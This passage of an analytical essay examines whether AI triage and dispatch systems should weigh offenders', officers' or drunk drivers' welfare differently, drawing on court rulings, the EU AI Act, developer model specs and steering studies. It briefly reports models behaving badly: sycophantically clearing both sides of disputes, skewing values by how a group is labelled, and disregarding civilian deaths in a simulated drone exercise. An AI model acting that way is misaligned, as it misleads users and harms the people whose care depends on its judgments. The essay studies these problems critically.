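This difference can change which patient is treated. Suppose one patient has a 60 per cent chance of surviving pneumonia and would then live for about 5 years, and another has a 50 per cent chance and would then live for about 30. The first patient can expect 3 extra years from treatment (0.6 × 5) and the second 15 (0.5 × 30). A doctor who wanted to save the most years would treat the second patient, but under the court's criterion the first would have priority.

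Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section made the patient's current, short-term chance of survival the only basis for allocating scarce beds, and banned disadvantage because of disability, frailty, age and several other characteristics. It didn't mention blame, but under this rule a doctor could not have moved a patient down the list for refusing a vaccine or causing a crash.

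Doctors challenged the law, and in September 2025 the court declared it void. The formal ruling, printed in the official gazette as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), is based on Article 12(1), the freedom to practise an occupation. The court did not hold that doctors have a constitutional right to choose patients as they like. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that a law may in principle limit doctors' freedom in this way, but the federal parliament had no power to pass this one.

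Germany's federal and state commissioners for disabled people stressed in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court hadn't ruled on the substance, and urged the sixteen states to agree on uniform rules. The decision therefore doesn't make it acceptable to rank patients by disability or life expectancy, and the state still has a duty to protect disabled people. But because of the decision, the federal triage rule no longer binds hospitals or the companies that sell them triage software.

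### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring. Genicot notes that lawmakers debated the social scoring ban much less than the one on real-time biometric identification. Their main change was to extend it to private companies as well as public authorities.

The ban applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts. Scoring people in this way isn't illegal in itself. It becomes illegal if the score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

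1. Treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
2. Treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or how serious it was.

One of these is enough. A score can come from the right context and still lead to a penalty that is far too harsh.

The table applies the ban to cases like those in earlier sections. No court has ruled on them, so the answers are only what the ban's wording suggests.

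| Use of an AI system | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Dispatch software scores people on their past convictions and sends ambulances to offenders last | Yes, because the data come from an unrelated context |
| Transplant software uses a year of missed medication to predict whether a new organ will fail | Probably not, if the prediction is sound |
| The same software strikes a patient off the list for arriving late twice in a year | Probably, because the penalty is out of proportion |
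| Triage software uses tonight's blood-alcohol level to judge the risk of an operation | No, because it isn't scoring behaviour over time |
| A chatbot tells a user that offenders' lives matter less | Probably not, because it isn't scoring any real person |

Software could take liability into account without much risk of breaching the ban. If it gave the drunk driver lower priority because he had just run over the patient beside him, it would be using one event in the context where that event happened. Discounting his welfare because of a burglary in 1996 is much closer to what the ban forbids. The Act never mentions desert or liability, but it separates them in roughly the way McMahan does by requiring a related context.

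The ban doesn't require equal treatment in general, though. A system that put off-duty police officers last without giving anyone a score could fall outside it, and would then be illegal only if it broke another law.

### Longer sentences for killing officers

The rules described so far restrict what a state or a machine may do to people in danger. Criminal courts have a different job, and a victim's role can matter a great deal there.

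In England and Wales, everyone convicted of murder gets a life sentence, and the judge decides how many years they must serve before they can apply for release. When an adult commits a murder with no special features, the judge usually starts from 15 years. Since 2015, when someone aged 21 or over has murdered a police or prison officer in the course of the officer's duty, the starting point has been a whole-life order, which means the offender will normally die in prison.

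A 2022 law made life sentences mandatory, except in exceptional circumstances, for people who unintentionally kill an on-duty emergency worker while committing a crime. Campaigners called it Harper's Law after Andrew Harper, a police officer who died in 2019 when thieves dragged him behind their car. It protects paramedics, nurses and firefighters as well as police, but applies only to some kinds of manslaughter. Prosecutors would normally charge a drunk driver who killed an emergency worker with a driving offence instead.

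The condition about duty is evidence that English law doesn't treat an officer's life as more valuable than a teacher's. If an officer's husband kills her at home in a quarrel about money, the special starting point doesn't apply, even though she was a police officer. It wouldn't apply to the off-duty officer in the ambulance case either.

A better explanation is that officers have to confront people who have a strong reason to kill them. A robber who already expects twenty years in prison has little to lose by shooting the officer arresting him, unless the law punishes that murder more severely than others. In *Roberts v Louisiana* (1977), the US Supreme Court also recognised a special interest in protecting public servants who regularly risk their lives for others. But it struck down Louisiana's automatic death penalty for killing an officer, because a jury must be able to consider the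 offender's circumstances.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the law, because paramedics also face violent people and the whole-life starting point doesn't cover them. A judge can still add years because the victim was performing a public service. Parliament was probably also expressing gratitude to the police, or anger on their behalf, and those motives are closer to desert and affiliation.

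### What a jury may hear about the victim

American courts have argued about whether a murderer's sentence should depend on who the victim was. In *Booth v Maryland* (1987), a jury heard a statement about the good qualities of a murdered elderly couple from Baltimore and their family's grief, then sentenced the killer to death. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four, reasoning that a killer often knows nothing about his victim's character or family, so these facts have little bearing on his culpability. The majority was also troubled by the idea that killing an admired person deserves more punishment than killing someone considered less worthy.

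Four years later, in *Payne v Tennessee* (1991), the court reversed itself. A man had stabbed a woman and her two-year-old daughter to death and badly wounded her three-year-old son. The boy's grandmother told the jury that he cried for his mother. By six votes to three, the court held that the constitution doesn't forbid such evidence, because a jury may consider the harm a crime has done as well as the offender's state of mind. The law often takes both into account. A robber who shoots at a guard and kills him is guilty of murder. If his gun had jammed, he would have been equally to blame but not guilty of murder.

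The *Payne* majority said the evidence was meant to show each victim as a unique person, not to invite juries to compare victims or to suggest that killing a devoted parent is worse than killing a scoundrel. Whatever the intention, a jury that hears a moving account of a loved mother may well react more strongly than one that hears nothing about a homeless man with no family. *Payne* gives good reasons for counting harm to survivors, but it doesn't really answer the worry in *Booth*.

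A survivor's grief is the survivor's own loss, so counting it doesn't change the weight given to the victim's life. Praise for the victim's character is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't describe a loss to any particular person.

### Compensation for victims with convictions

Britain compensates victims of violent crime from public money, but a victim's conduct can reduce or rule out an award in two ways. Officials can refuse or reduce it if the victim's behaviour before, during or after the incident makes a full award inappropriate, for example because the victim started the fight. They can't do so merely because the victim was drunk and therefore an easier target. Officials must also refuse an award to anyone with an unspent conviction (one the law doesn't yet treat as expired) that led to a prison or community sentence. If an unspent conviction led to a lesser sentence, they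 normally reduce or refuse the award.

The UK Supreme Court considered the second rule in *A and B v Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority* (2021). A and B were twin brothers from Lithuania whom traffickers had brought to Britain and forced to work. Before that, Lithuanian courts had sentenced one brother to prison for burglary and the other for theft. The brothers argued that the rule discriminated against them under the European Convention on Human Rights.

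The court accepted that having such a conviction could count as a status under discrimination law, so the government had to justify the rule, and it held that the government had done so. Parliament had limited money to distribute, could decide that people who had seriously harmed society should not share in it, and could use a clear rule instead of examining each case. The brothers' convictions were unrelated to their being trafficked, so they had no claim to an exception on that ground.

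The rule about starting a fight resembles liability, because it concerns the victim's part in the injury. The rule about convictions can't be based on liability, because a burglary in Lithuania did nothing to cause forced labour in Britain years later. The convictions rule is based on desert, and it is the clearest example here of a law that lets unrelated past conduct reduce what a victim receives.

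### Do these laws contradict equal protection?

The European Court of Human Rights applied both kinds of rule in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. The court held by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated their right to life, because the authorities had planned the operation so badly that the killings weren't absolutely necessary. The three IRA members' intention to plant a bomb didn't reduce their protection under that right, but the court refused to award their families damages because of it.

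That is consistent if protection, punishment and compensation are separate questions. Protection concerns what may happen to a person whose life is at stake. Punishment concerns what the offender has done, and a longer sentence for killing an officer takes nothing away from any other victim. Within limits, a government can choose who receives compensation from public funds.

There are also practical reasons for the difference. A court can hear evidence, match the penalty to the offence and correct its mistakes on appeal, but an ambulance crew can do none of these.

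These reasons explain the sentencing laws better than the British compensation rule. Compensation is meant to address an injury, and the twins' injuries were as bad as those of a victim with no record. If a burglary doesn't make it acceptable to leave a man in forced labour, it's not obvious why it should stop him from getting help to recover. The government can reply that the rule doesn't affect his other rights, including his rights to emergency care and to sue the traffickers. That is a fair answer to the objection that the law values him less, but it doesn't explain why he should be punished twice.

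An AI developer can't derive a welfare weight from any of these laws. A whole-life order for murdering an officer doesn't imply that an ambulance should collect the officer first, and a refused payment doesn't imply that a burglar should wait longer for a kidney. A model trained on court reports and newspapers might still draw that inference, because its training data will contain much more about heavy sentences for killing police officers than about the reasons for them.

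### Which rules bind an AI system's provider or user?

Many of these rules apply directly to states and only indirectly to companies. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2021 that constitutional bans on discrimination don't directly bind private parties, although judges must take those bans into account when interpreting private law. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee restricts the government, not private firms.

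| Rule | Where | Whom it binds | Effect on role or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Germany | Manufacturers, who must formally declare that the vehicle complies | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | EU | Manufacturers seeking EU approval | The same, and no priority for passengers |
| Ethics commission's Rule 9 | Germany | Nobody, since it is advice | Involvement in the risk can count |
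| Rulings of 2006 and 2021 | Germany | The state | Attackers are liable, and disability can't count against a patient |
| AI Act, ban on social scoring | EU | Providers and users, public or private | No penalties from unrelated contexts or out of proportion |
| Data protection law on criminal records | EU | Anyone who processes the records | Needs official control or specific legal permission |
| Fourteenth Amendment | United States | Federal states and their agencies | Mild limits on rules about offenders or jobs |

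The German car rules cover only vehicles that can drive without a human driver, and a Bundestag research paper describes Germany as a pioneer in regulating them. The social scoring ban is broader, covering a foreign company that sells its system in the EU and a hospital that uses an ordinary chatbot to score its patients. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt, so the Act wouldn't apply to a program used only to pick targets for an army.

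The AI Act also classes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients as high-risk. This classification will require testing, record-keeping and human oversight, though most of these requirements don't apply yet. They would make it easier to discover that a dispatch system was putting offenders last.

American law gives offenders less protection of this kind. Courts uphold laws that single out people with criminal records or particular jobs as long as there is some rational reason for them. Federal law against discrimination in health care covers race, sex, age and disability, but not convictions or occupations. Prisoners have a right to treatment for serious medical needs, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Estelle v Gamble* (1976), and hospitals with emergency departments generally have to stabilise anyone who comes in. These rules guarantee some care, but they don't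 determine who should get it first.

None of these laws specifies how a chatbot should answer a user who asks whether the ambulance should take the drunk driver or the pedestrian. The company that trains the model is almost entirely free to decide how it gives ordinary advice of this kind.

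## What do developers tell their models, and can the weight given to desert be set?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, but neither has published a rule on how much the welfare of an offender, a police officer or a soldier should count. The weight their models give each one depends instead on general guidance about harm and fairness, and on what the models learned in training. Researchers have shown that a few sentences of instruction can change how much weight a model gives desert, but they can't yet set that weight precisely.

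### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

The constitution distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should merely take into account. If an ambulance service used Claude for dispatch, the service and its dispatchers would be in the first group and the patients in the second. Claude should therefore care about the drunk driver, the pedestrian and the officer, but this distinction doesn't settle whether it should care about them equally.

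The more specific guidance on harm tells Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented to the risk and how vulnerable they are. Claude should also consider how responsible it would be for the harm. The guidance doesn't mention whether the person harmed was to blame, so it gives no reason to put the drunk driver last. If he is the worst hurt, his vulnerability may count in his favour.

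Claude should also weigh values such as fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups. A business may not use Claude to discriminate illegally against its users on the basis of protected characteristics. But a crash victim isn't a user, and the law doesn't usually protect people from discrimination for having a conviction or working for the police. The constitution does mention soldiers, but as an example for Claude to follow, since a soldier might refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters.

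On political topics, Claude should give balanced information and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. This may affect whether it writes "undocumented immigrants" or "illegal aliens", but a model can use neutral terms and still rank immigration officers last in a forced choice.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when a model's judgment may not be robust, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All three conditions seem to apply to ranking patients by blame, so there is a good case for an explicit rule by Anthropic's own criteria. A mistake can kill someone, models' choices change with the wording of the question, and a caller could invent a criminal record for someone he dislikes.

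They also warn that training a model to do one narrow thing can change how it behaves elsewhere. Their example is a model that is trained always to recommend professional help and learns from this that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A model trained to send ambulances to drunk drivers last might similarly learn that offenders matter less in general.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

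OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The choice between the crash victims is one such situation.

Two of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec are relevant to weighing harms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimizing harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. It describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Neither definition covers how to compare a harm to one person with a harm to another.

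The reference to norms could fill part of this gap, since triage rules generally exclude blame. But social and professional norms can conflict. Two-thirds of the people in Chan and colleagues' kidney survey chose the patient without the bad habit, while UNOS's ethics committee advises against similar judgments of patients. A hospital's model should presumably follow the professional norm. It's less clear what a chatbot should do when a user only wants to know who deserved the kidney.

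The 2025 version of the Spec called for models to treat people consistently, rely only on relevant factors and not favour anyone because of a protected trait. That rules out preferring a patient because of race, but it doesn't settle the case of the drunk driver, because people disagree about whether his drinking is relevant.

The Spec also ranks its principles by who can override them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. The table applies the hierarchy to a hypothetical rule that a model must not give an offender's welfare less weight.

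| Level of the rule | What would happen if a user wanted offenders to go last |
|---|---|
| Root | The rule would still apply, because only OpenAI can change it |
| User | The user could switch the rule off with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The rule could give way even without an explicit instruction, for instance if the user's hostility to offenders was obvious from context |

The same sentence could therefore protect offenders firmly or hardly at all, depending on its level. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that customization in its own products would never override any principle above the guideline level. It encouraged other companies that build on its models to do the same but did not require it.

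Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example with an injured robber and an injured shopkeeper would be more useful. One new root-level rule is relevant to the battlefield tests described earlier. Unless explicitly told otherwise, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. Under this rule, ignoring the dead civilians in Vals AI's drone exercise would have been hard to justify.

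### Google, xAI and the US government

Google and xAI have published much less. Google's short policy guidelines for its Gemini app cover discriminatory content and balance on disputed topics, but not whom to save. In 2025 xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives its Grok models. One of them let Grok ignore the format of a political question designed to force a partisan answer. A model that applied this instruction to a choice between an immigration officer and an immigrant could decline to choose. The 2025 versions of both companies' documents had no rule on offenders, police or desert.

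President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that the US government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

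The order doesn't mention welfare weights, but it does include an example of an extreme trade-off. One of its complaints is that a model said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The low exchange rates for immigration officers probably wouldn't breach the order, because if Claude Haiku 4.5 picked up its preference from angry writing on the internet, nobody built it in intentionally. The Department of Homeland Security, which employs these officers, might still refuse to buy a model that valued one other American as much as a hundred of them. A company that deliberately gave officers a low weight would be more likely to breach the order, unless it disclosed the weight to users. The order therefore restricts hidden political judgments more than it requires equal concern for everyone.

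### High desert and low desert

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on making a model's values adjustable. Its In the Moment programme aims to build systems that make difficult decisions, such as battlefield triage, as a trusted human would.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues did some of the programme's early work by giving 62 triage scenarios to four small models that are now well out of date. Cognitive scientists designed each scenario mainly to test one of six attributes, and twelve scenarios were about moral desert. The researchers labelled each possible answer to a scenario as high or low on the attribute it tested.

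Each attribute had two prompts. The high-desert prompt told the model to favour patients with moral merit, and allowed it to withhold resources from people hurt during "nefarious activities" or through personal neglect. The low-desert prompt told the model to ignore moral merit, rather than to favour wrongdoers, and to consider things like medical urgency.

The high-desert prompt treats very different people alike. A robber shot by a shopkeeper is culpable and was liable to defensive force, while a hiker who forgot his insulin has harmed only himself. Hu and colleagues also put favouring the "virtuous or innocent" in their *low-fairness* prompt, which told the model to let its reasoning reflect its prejudices, so they present the same preference as a moral principle in one prompt and a prejudice in the other.

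#### Voting for and against

A prompt alone didn't always work, so Hu and colleagues added a form of weighted voting. They asked each question five times with the high prompt and five times with the low one. To steer a model towards high desert, they counted each answer given under the high prompt as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer given under the low prompt as a vote against the option chosen.

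Suppose a model has to choose between an injured robber and an injured shop clerk, and that each vote counts equally.

| | Robber | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the high-desert prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Choices with the low-desert prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Score for high desert | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The clerk wins, although nine of the ten answers favoured the robber. The voting picks the option that the high-desert prompt makes more common, even if that option is still rare. This helps on a test where every scenario has a correct high-desert answer, but it would be a dangerous way to send ambulances, because one stray answer can decide who gets help first.

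For the low desert setting, the signs reverse, so the robber is chosen. With only two options, the high and low settings must choose different patients unless the votes tie. But two doctors who disagree about desert would often choose the same patient, for instance if the robber were dying and the clerk had a cut finger.

#### What the steering achieved

The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave these results, averaged over all six attributes:

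| Method | Correct when steered high | Correct when steered low |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Prompt and weighted voting | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The improvement came from the votes against, since repeating only the high prompt or only the low one added nothing. Steering worked about as well for desert as for the average attribute, but it didn't work on every model. Falcon 7B stayed below 50 per cent in both directions even with the voting.

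In one of the published examples, an ambulance worker has already loaded a wounded robber when she learns that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The researchers had told Llama only to favour patients already in its care. Llama chose to keep the robber in the ambulance, but it also said that a patient's actions shouldn't affect their worthiness of care, although the instruction hadn't mentioned desert.

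### The same test on newer models

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, built software for comparing ways of steering a model and reused the same scenarios. In one, a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. With the high-desert prompt, it chose the other person, citing that person's "moral merit". Desert therefore outweighed medical need in this case, rather than only breaking a tie.

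The results for the twelve desert scenarios combine both directions. A model that gives the same answer whatever the prompt is right once per scenario, so it scores 50 per cent. If each scenario has one high answer and one low answer, readers can work out from a model's score how many scenarios it changed its answer in.

| Model | Correct answers on desert | Scenarios in which the model followed both prompts, less any in which it did the reverse |
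|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83.3% (20 of 24) | 8 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% (18 of 24) | 6 of 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 4 of 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 4 of 12 |
| Kaleido (both sizes) | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 9 of 12 |

Kaleido is a model built to estimate which values bear on an action and whether they support it. Among the ordinary chat models, the two largest were the hardest to steer on desert. They may tend to keep moral merit out of treatment decisions, or they may have given more weight to the medical facts. The difference could also be chance, since there were only twelve scenarios and Mistral and the largest Llama model differed by four answers.

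The programme's later software has separate settings for merit and affiliation. This is an improvement, because a medic who favours a soldier for shielding a child is making a different choice from one who favours him for being on the same side.

None of these prompts sets a welfare weight. "High desert" could mean a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 for the thief, and the twelve scenarios can't show which. To calibrate the setting, researchers would have to vary how much each patient stood to gain and find the point at which the model switches patients under a given prompt.

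### Weights from a survey on kidneys

An earlier project did produce numbers. In 2018 Rachel Freedman and colleagues, including John Dickerson, adapted the algorithm behind kidney exchanges. In an exchange, patients swap donors with each other when their own relatives' blood or tissue doesn't match theirs. The algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the researchers wanted to use the public's values to choose between them.

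They asked nearly 300 people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, health and drinking before diagnosis. From the choices they calculated a score for each kind of patient:

| Patient | One drink a month | Five drinks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, healthy | 1.000 | 0.103 |
| Aged 30, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, healthy | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.003 |

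The scores predict how often people choose one patient over another:

P(A over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

For the two healthy 30-year-olds, this is 1 / 1.103, so about 91 per cent of people would choose the light drinker. As with the Moral Machine, this percentage doesn't mean they value the heavy drinker's life at a tenth of the light drinker's. Some may also have expected the heavy drinker to do worse after the transplant.

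The algorithm nevertheless adds up the scores as if they were welfare weights. Suppose one set of swaps would save a healthy 30-year-old light drinker and a 70-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer, for a total of 1.003. Another set would save two healthy 30-year-olds who drink heavily, for a total of 0.206. The algorithm picks the first set, so the 70-year-old, who has the lowest score of all, gets a kidney and the two 30-year-olds in the other set don't. Nobody in the survey had compared groups like these.

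The algorithm limits the damage the scores can do by maximizing the number of transplants first and using the scores only to break ties, so it would never save two light drinkers instead of three heavy drinkers. Freedman and colleagues tested the method in simulations and presented it as a demonstration, not as a recommendation of these particular weights.

### Retraining a model's preferences

A developer can also change a model's preferences by training, which leaves no instruction for anyone to read. Mazeika and colleagues did this after measuring the exchange rates discussed earlier. They had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with backgrounds drawn from US census data. The simulated members discussed pairs of outcomes and voted on them. Mazeika and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the votes. On comparisons left out of the training, its agreement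 with the assembly rose from about 73 to 91 per cent, and its political bias shrank.

This shows that training can change exchange rates, but no member of the public took part, so the new rates may not be what the public wants. If the model simulating the citizens is biased against immigration officers, the simulated citizens may be too, and the training would then pass that bias on.

A real assembly would avoid this problem but might well vote to take blame into account. Training could also exaggerate the result, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the model might put the light drinker first more often than the assembly did.

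### Who should hold the control?

Whether users should be able to set the weight given to desert depends on who bears the consequences. A user who asks a chatbot what a retributivist would say about the drunk driver should get a full answer, because the user can reject it and nobody loses a place in an ambulance as a result. OpenAI's aim of maximizing users' autonomy fits this case well, but not that of an ambulance dispatcher, who decides what happens to someone else by typing "drunks go last".

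Hospitals know more about medicine than developers or legislators do, so they have a good claim to set rules about prognosis, but they have no special expertise in desert. If two hospitals in one city gave desert different weights, a drunk driver's chance of survival could depend on which one sent the ambulance.

Armies have the weakest claim to a setting for desert or affiliation, although In the Moment was designed with them in mind. A system that imitates a trusted medic is an improvement only if the medic decides well, and medics in Gross's workshop put their own comrade first. Commanders already set rules about who can enter a field hospital, and once wounded enemies are inside, Article 12 permits no use of such a setting.

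A legislature is better placed to settle a moral dispute, because it can debate the rule in public and courts can review it. But offenders are unpopular and in some places can't vote, so a majority could easily give their welfare too little weight. Constitutional limits like Germany's help protect against this.

Developers can't avoid some control over the weight a model gives to desert, because the model will have some tendency even if nobody chooses it. A company that sells one model in a hundred countries could end up setting the same weight for all of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes leaving control of AI in the hands of a few. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns against a model that privately decides what society should choose.

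The most defensible arrangement is probably for developers to have models weigh patients equally by default when helping to allocate care, and to stop users and hospitals from changing that default. A legislature could allow narrow exceptions, such as using fault to break a tie between a driver and the person he hit. Hospitals would apply these exceptions and record each use. The exceptions should be given to the model as written instructions rather than trained into it, so that the driver's family and a court can read the rule that gave him lower priority.

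## Are there reasons for an AI system to ignore desert where a person might not?

An AI system could have reasons to ignore desert even if desert matters. Suppose the drunk driver does deserve to wait. A paramedic who saw him swerve across the road might be right to take the pedestrian first, but it doesn't follow that a dispatch program should do the same. The program has only the callers' accounts and its database, it may handle every emergency in the region, and nobody has appointed it to judge anyone.

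### Accusations a model can't check

A caller who says the other driver is drunk may be mistaken, or may be the drunk driver. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude often can't verify what people tell it or consult a colleague, and that someone may be trying to deceive it. They add that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for any harm. Assigning responsibility this way is fair to the model, but it doesn't help a sober driver who lost his place in the ambulance because of a lie.

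Some models also tend to side with whoever is telling the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave models a version of each conflict from each side and asked whether the narrator was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of conflicts through the interface for programmers, and in 43 per cent through the public chat page. Models could only answer yes or no, so one that thought neither side had done much wrong would also clear both. But if a dispatch program behaved like this, the order of treatment could depend on whether the driver or the pedestrian phoned first.

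A user could also move someone down a list just by changing the label, because Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" at least 40 times as much as "illegal aliens". But people are sensitive to wording too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to moral dilemmas, such as a victim's screams or the fact that the hostages were family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change moved the answers by 8 to 12 points.

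Sensitivity to wording isn't in itself a reason to hold machines to a different rule than people. But a user can try ten descriptions on a model in a minute and keep the one that works, whereas a paramedic would notice if someone asked her the same question ten times.

### Ten thousand rescues

Suppose a program makes 10,000 choices about who goes first, each between one person labelled "offender" and one person without that label. Five per cent of the labels are false, so 500 of the labelled people are innocent. The program gives every labelled person's welfare a weight of 0.5. Going first raises each person's chance of survival by between 0 and 100 percentage points, with every value equally likely.

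With equal weights, the person with the label would go first in half of the choices. With a weight of w, he goes first only if w times his gain is more than the other person's gain, which happens in w/2 of the choices. The difference gives the number of innocent people who lose priority:

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 125

On average, these 125 people would have gained 67 points by going first, and the people who replace them gain 50. About 83 more of the innocent people therefore die, and about 62 more of the others live.

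| Change to the calculation | Innocent people who lose priority |
|---|---|
| None | 125 |
| 100,000 choices | 1,250 |
| 1% of labels false | 25 |
| 20% of labels false | 500 |
| Weight of 0.9 | 25 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 225 |
| Weight of 0 | 250 |

The number of innocent people affected grows in proportion to the number of choices and the share of false labels. The weight can change the outcome for only half of the 500, because the other half would have gone second anyway. With a weight of 0.99, the label would only break near-ties, and two or three innocent people would lose their place. But if everyone stood to gain exactly the same, that weight would put all 500 second, whereas a coin toss would have put about 250 of them first.

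More than 5 per cent of labels may be false. Suppose 2 per cent of patients are offenders, and a database check flags all of them but also 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 200 offenders and 98 innocent people, so about a third of the labels would be false. With that share of false labels, about 820 innocent people would lose priority instead of 125.

A defender of desert could allow for mistakes by raising the weight given to people labelled as offenders. If a real offender's weight should be 0.5 and 5 per cent of the labels are false, the average weight for people with that label should be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. This hardly helps, since 119 innocent people would still lose priority.

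In all, the discount leads the program to reverse 2,500 choices, each time passing over the person who would gain more, and about 417 more people die as a result. False labels account for only about 21 of these deaths. Someone who believes that offenders' welfare should count for half has already accepted the other 396, and might accept 21 more. The argument from error is therefore strong when labels are unreliable, but it probably won't persuade a convinced retributivist who has good records.

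### One model, many decisions

If a thousand ambulance crews each made ten of these choices, with the same discount and the same share of false labels, they would also put about 125 innocent people second. Using one program for everything doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it can make the same person suffer them repeatedly.

If an innocent man needs an ambulance three times, and three different crews each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking him for an offender, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 8,000. If the crews all rely on a single record that has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly listing him as an offender, the chance rises to 1 in 20. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes this risk as outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In its experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made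 the problem worse.

Buying programs from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither study was about guilt or blame, but models that share other mistakes may well share mistakes about guilt and blame too.

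In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people worry too much about shared algorithms. They mostly discuss hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people unemployed however many algorithms employers use. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one system. Both points apply to ambulances, because their number doesn't depend on the software and correcting a false record in a shared database corrects it everywhere.

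The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified. This reply applies less well to patients, since two patients with the same injuries do seem to have equal claims, and a false record lowers one patient's chances every time. An AI system's scale is a good reason to audit it and let people correct their records, but a weaker reason to ignore desert altogether.

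### Who may punish, and who may answer?

Neither a dispatch program nor an ambulance crew has a court's legal authority to punish, so lacking that authority gives an AI system no reason to ignore desert that a human rescuer wouldn't also have. A legislature could also give a program some of that authority. And the lack of it doesn't affect liability to defensive harm, because a bystander who stops a knife attack isn't punishing the attacker and needs no official appointment.

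A defendant in court can answer the charge, but a man on a stretcher may be unconscious and unable to respond to an accusation. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tried using AI agents to defend the accused. They note that legal models usually learn from court documents that state the facts as the prosecution sees them. They collected 3,412 South Korean cases that ended in acquittal, and a model trained to predict verdicts predicted guilty verdicts for 82.93 per cent of the defendants.

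The paper's own system uses one small model as both judge and defence lawyer. The lawyer argues at three stages: whether the act was a crime, whether it was justified, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. The system's best reported figure for the same acquittals was 16.69 per cent.

Part of that improvement comes from being more lenient to everyone. On another set of cases, adding the lawyer to an otherwise similar system cut wrongful convictions from 53 to 11 per cent, but raised the share of guilty defendants who were cleared from 4 to 34 per cent. Jeong and Lee accept that the lawyer mainly shifts the threshold for guilt and doesn't improve the reasoning.

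An AI lawyer also has only the file to work from. It can suggest that someone may have spiked the driver's drinks, but only the driver or his friends can say whether anyone did. A transplant committee has time to ask the patient, so the lack of a chance to reply is a much stronger objection to using blame in ambulance dispatch than in organ allocation.

### The case against ignoring it
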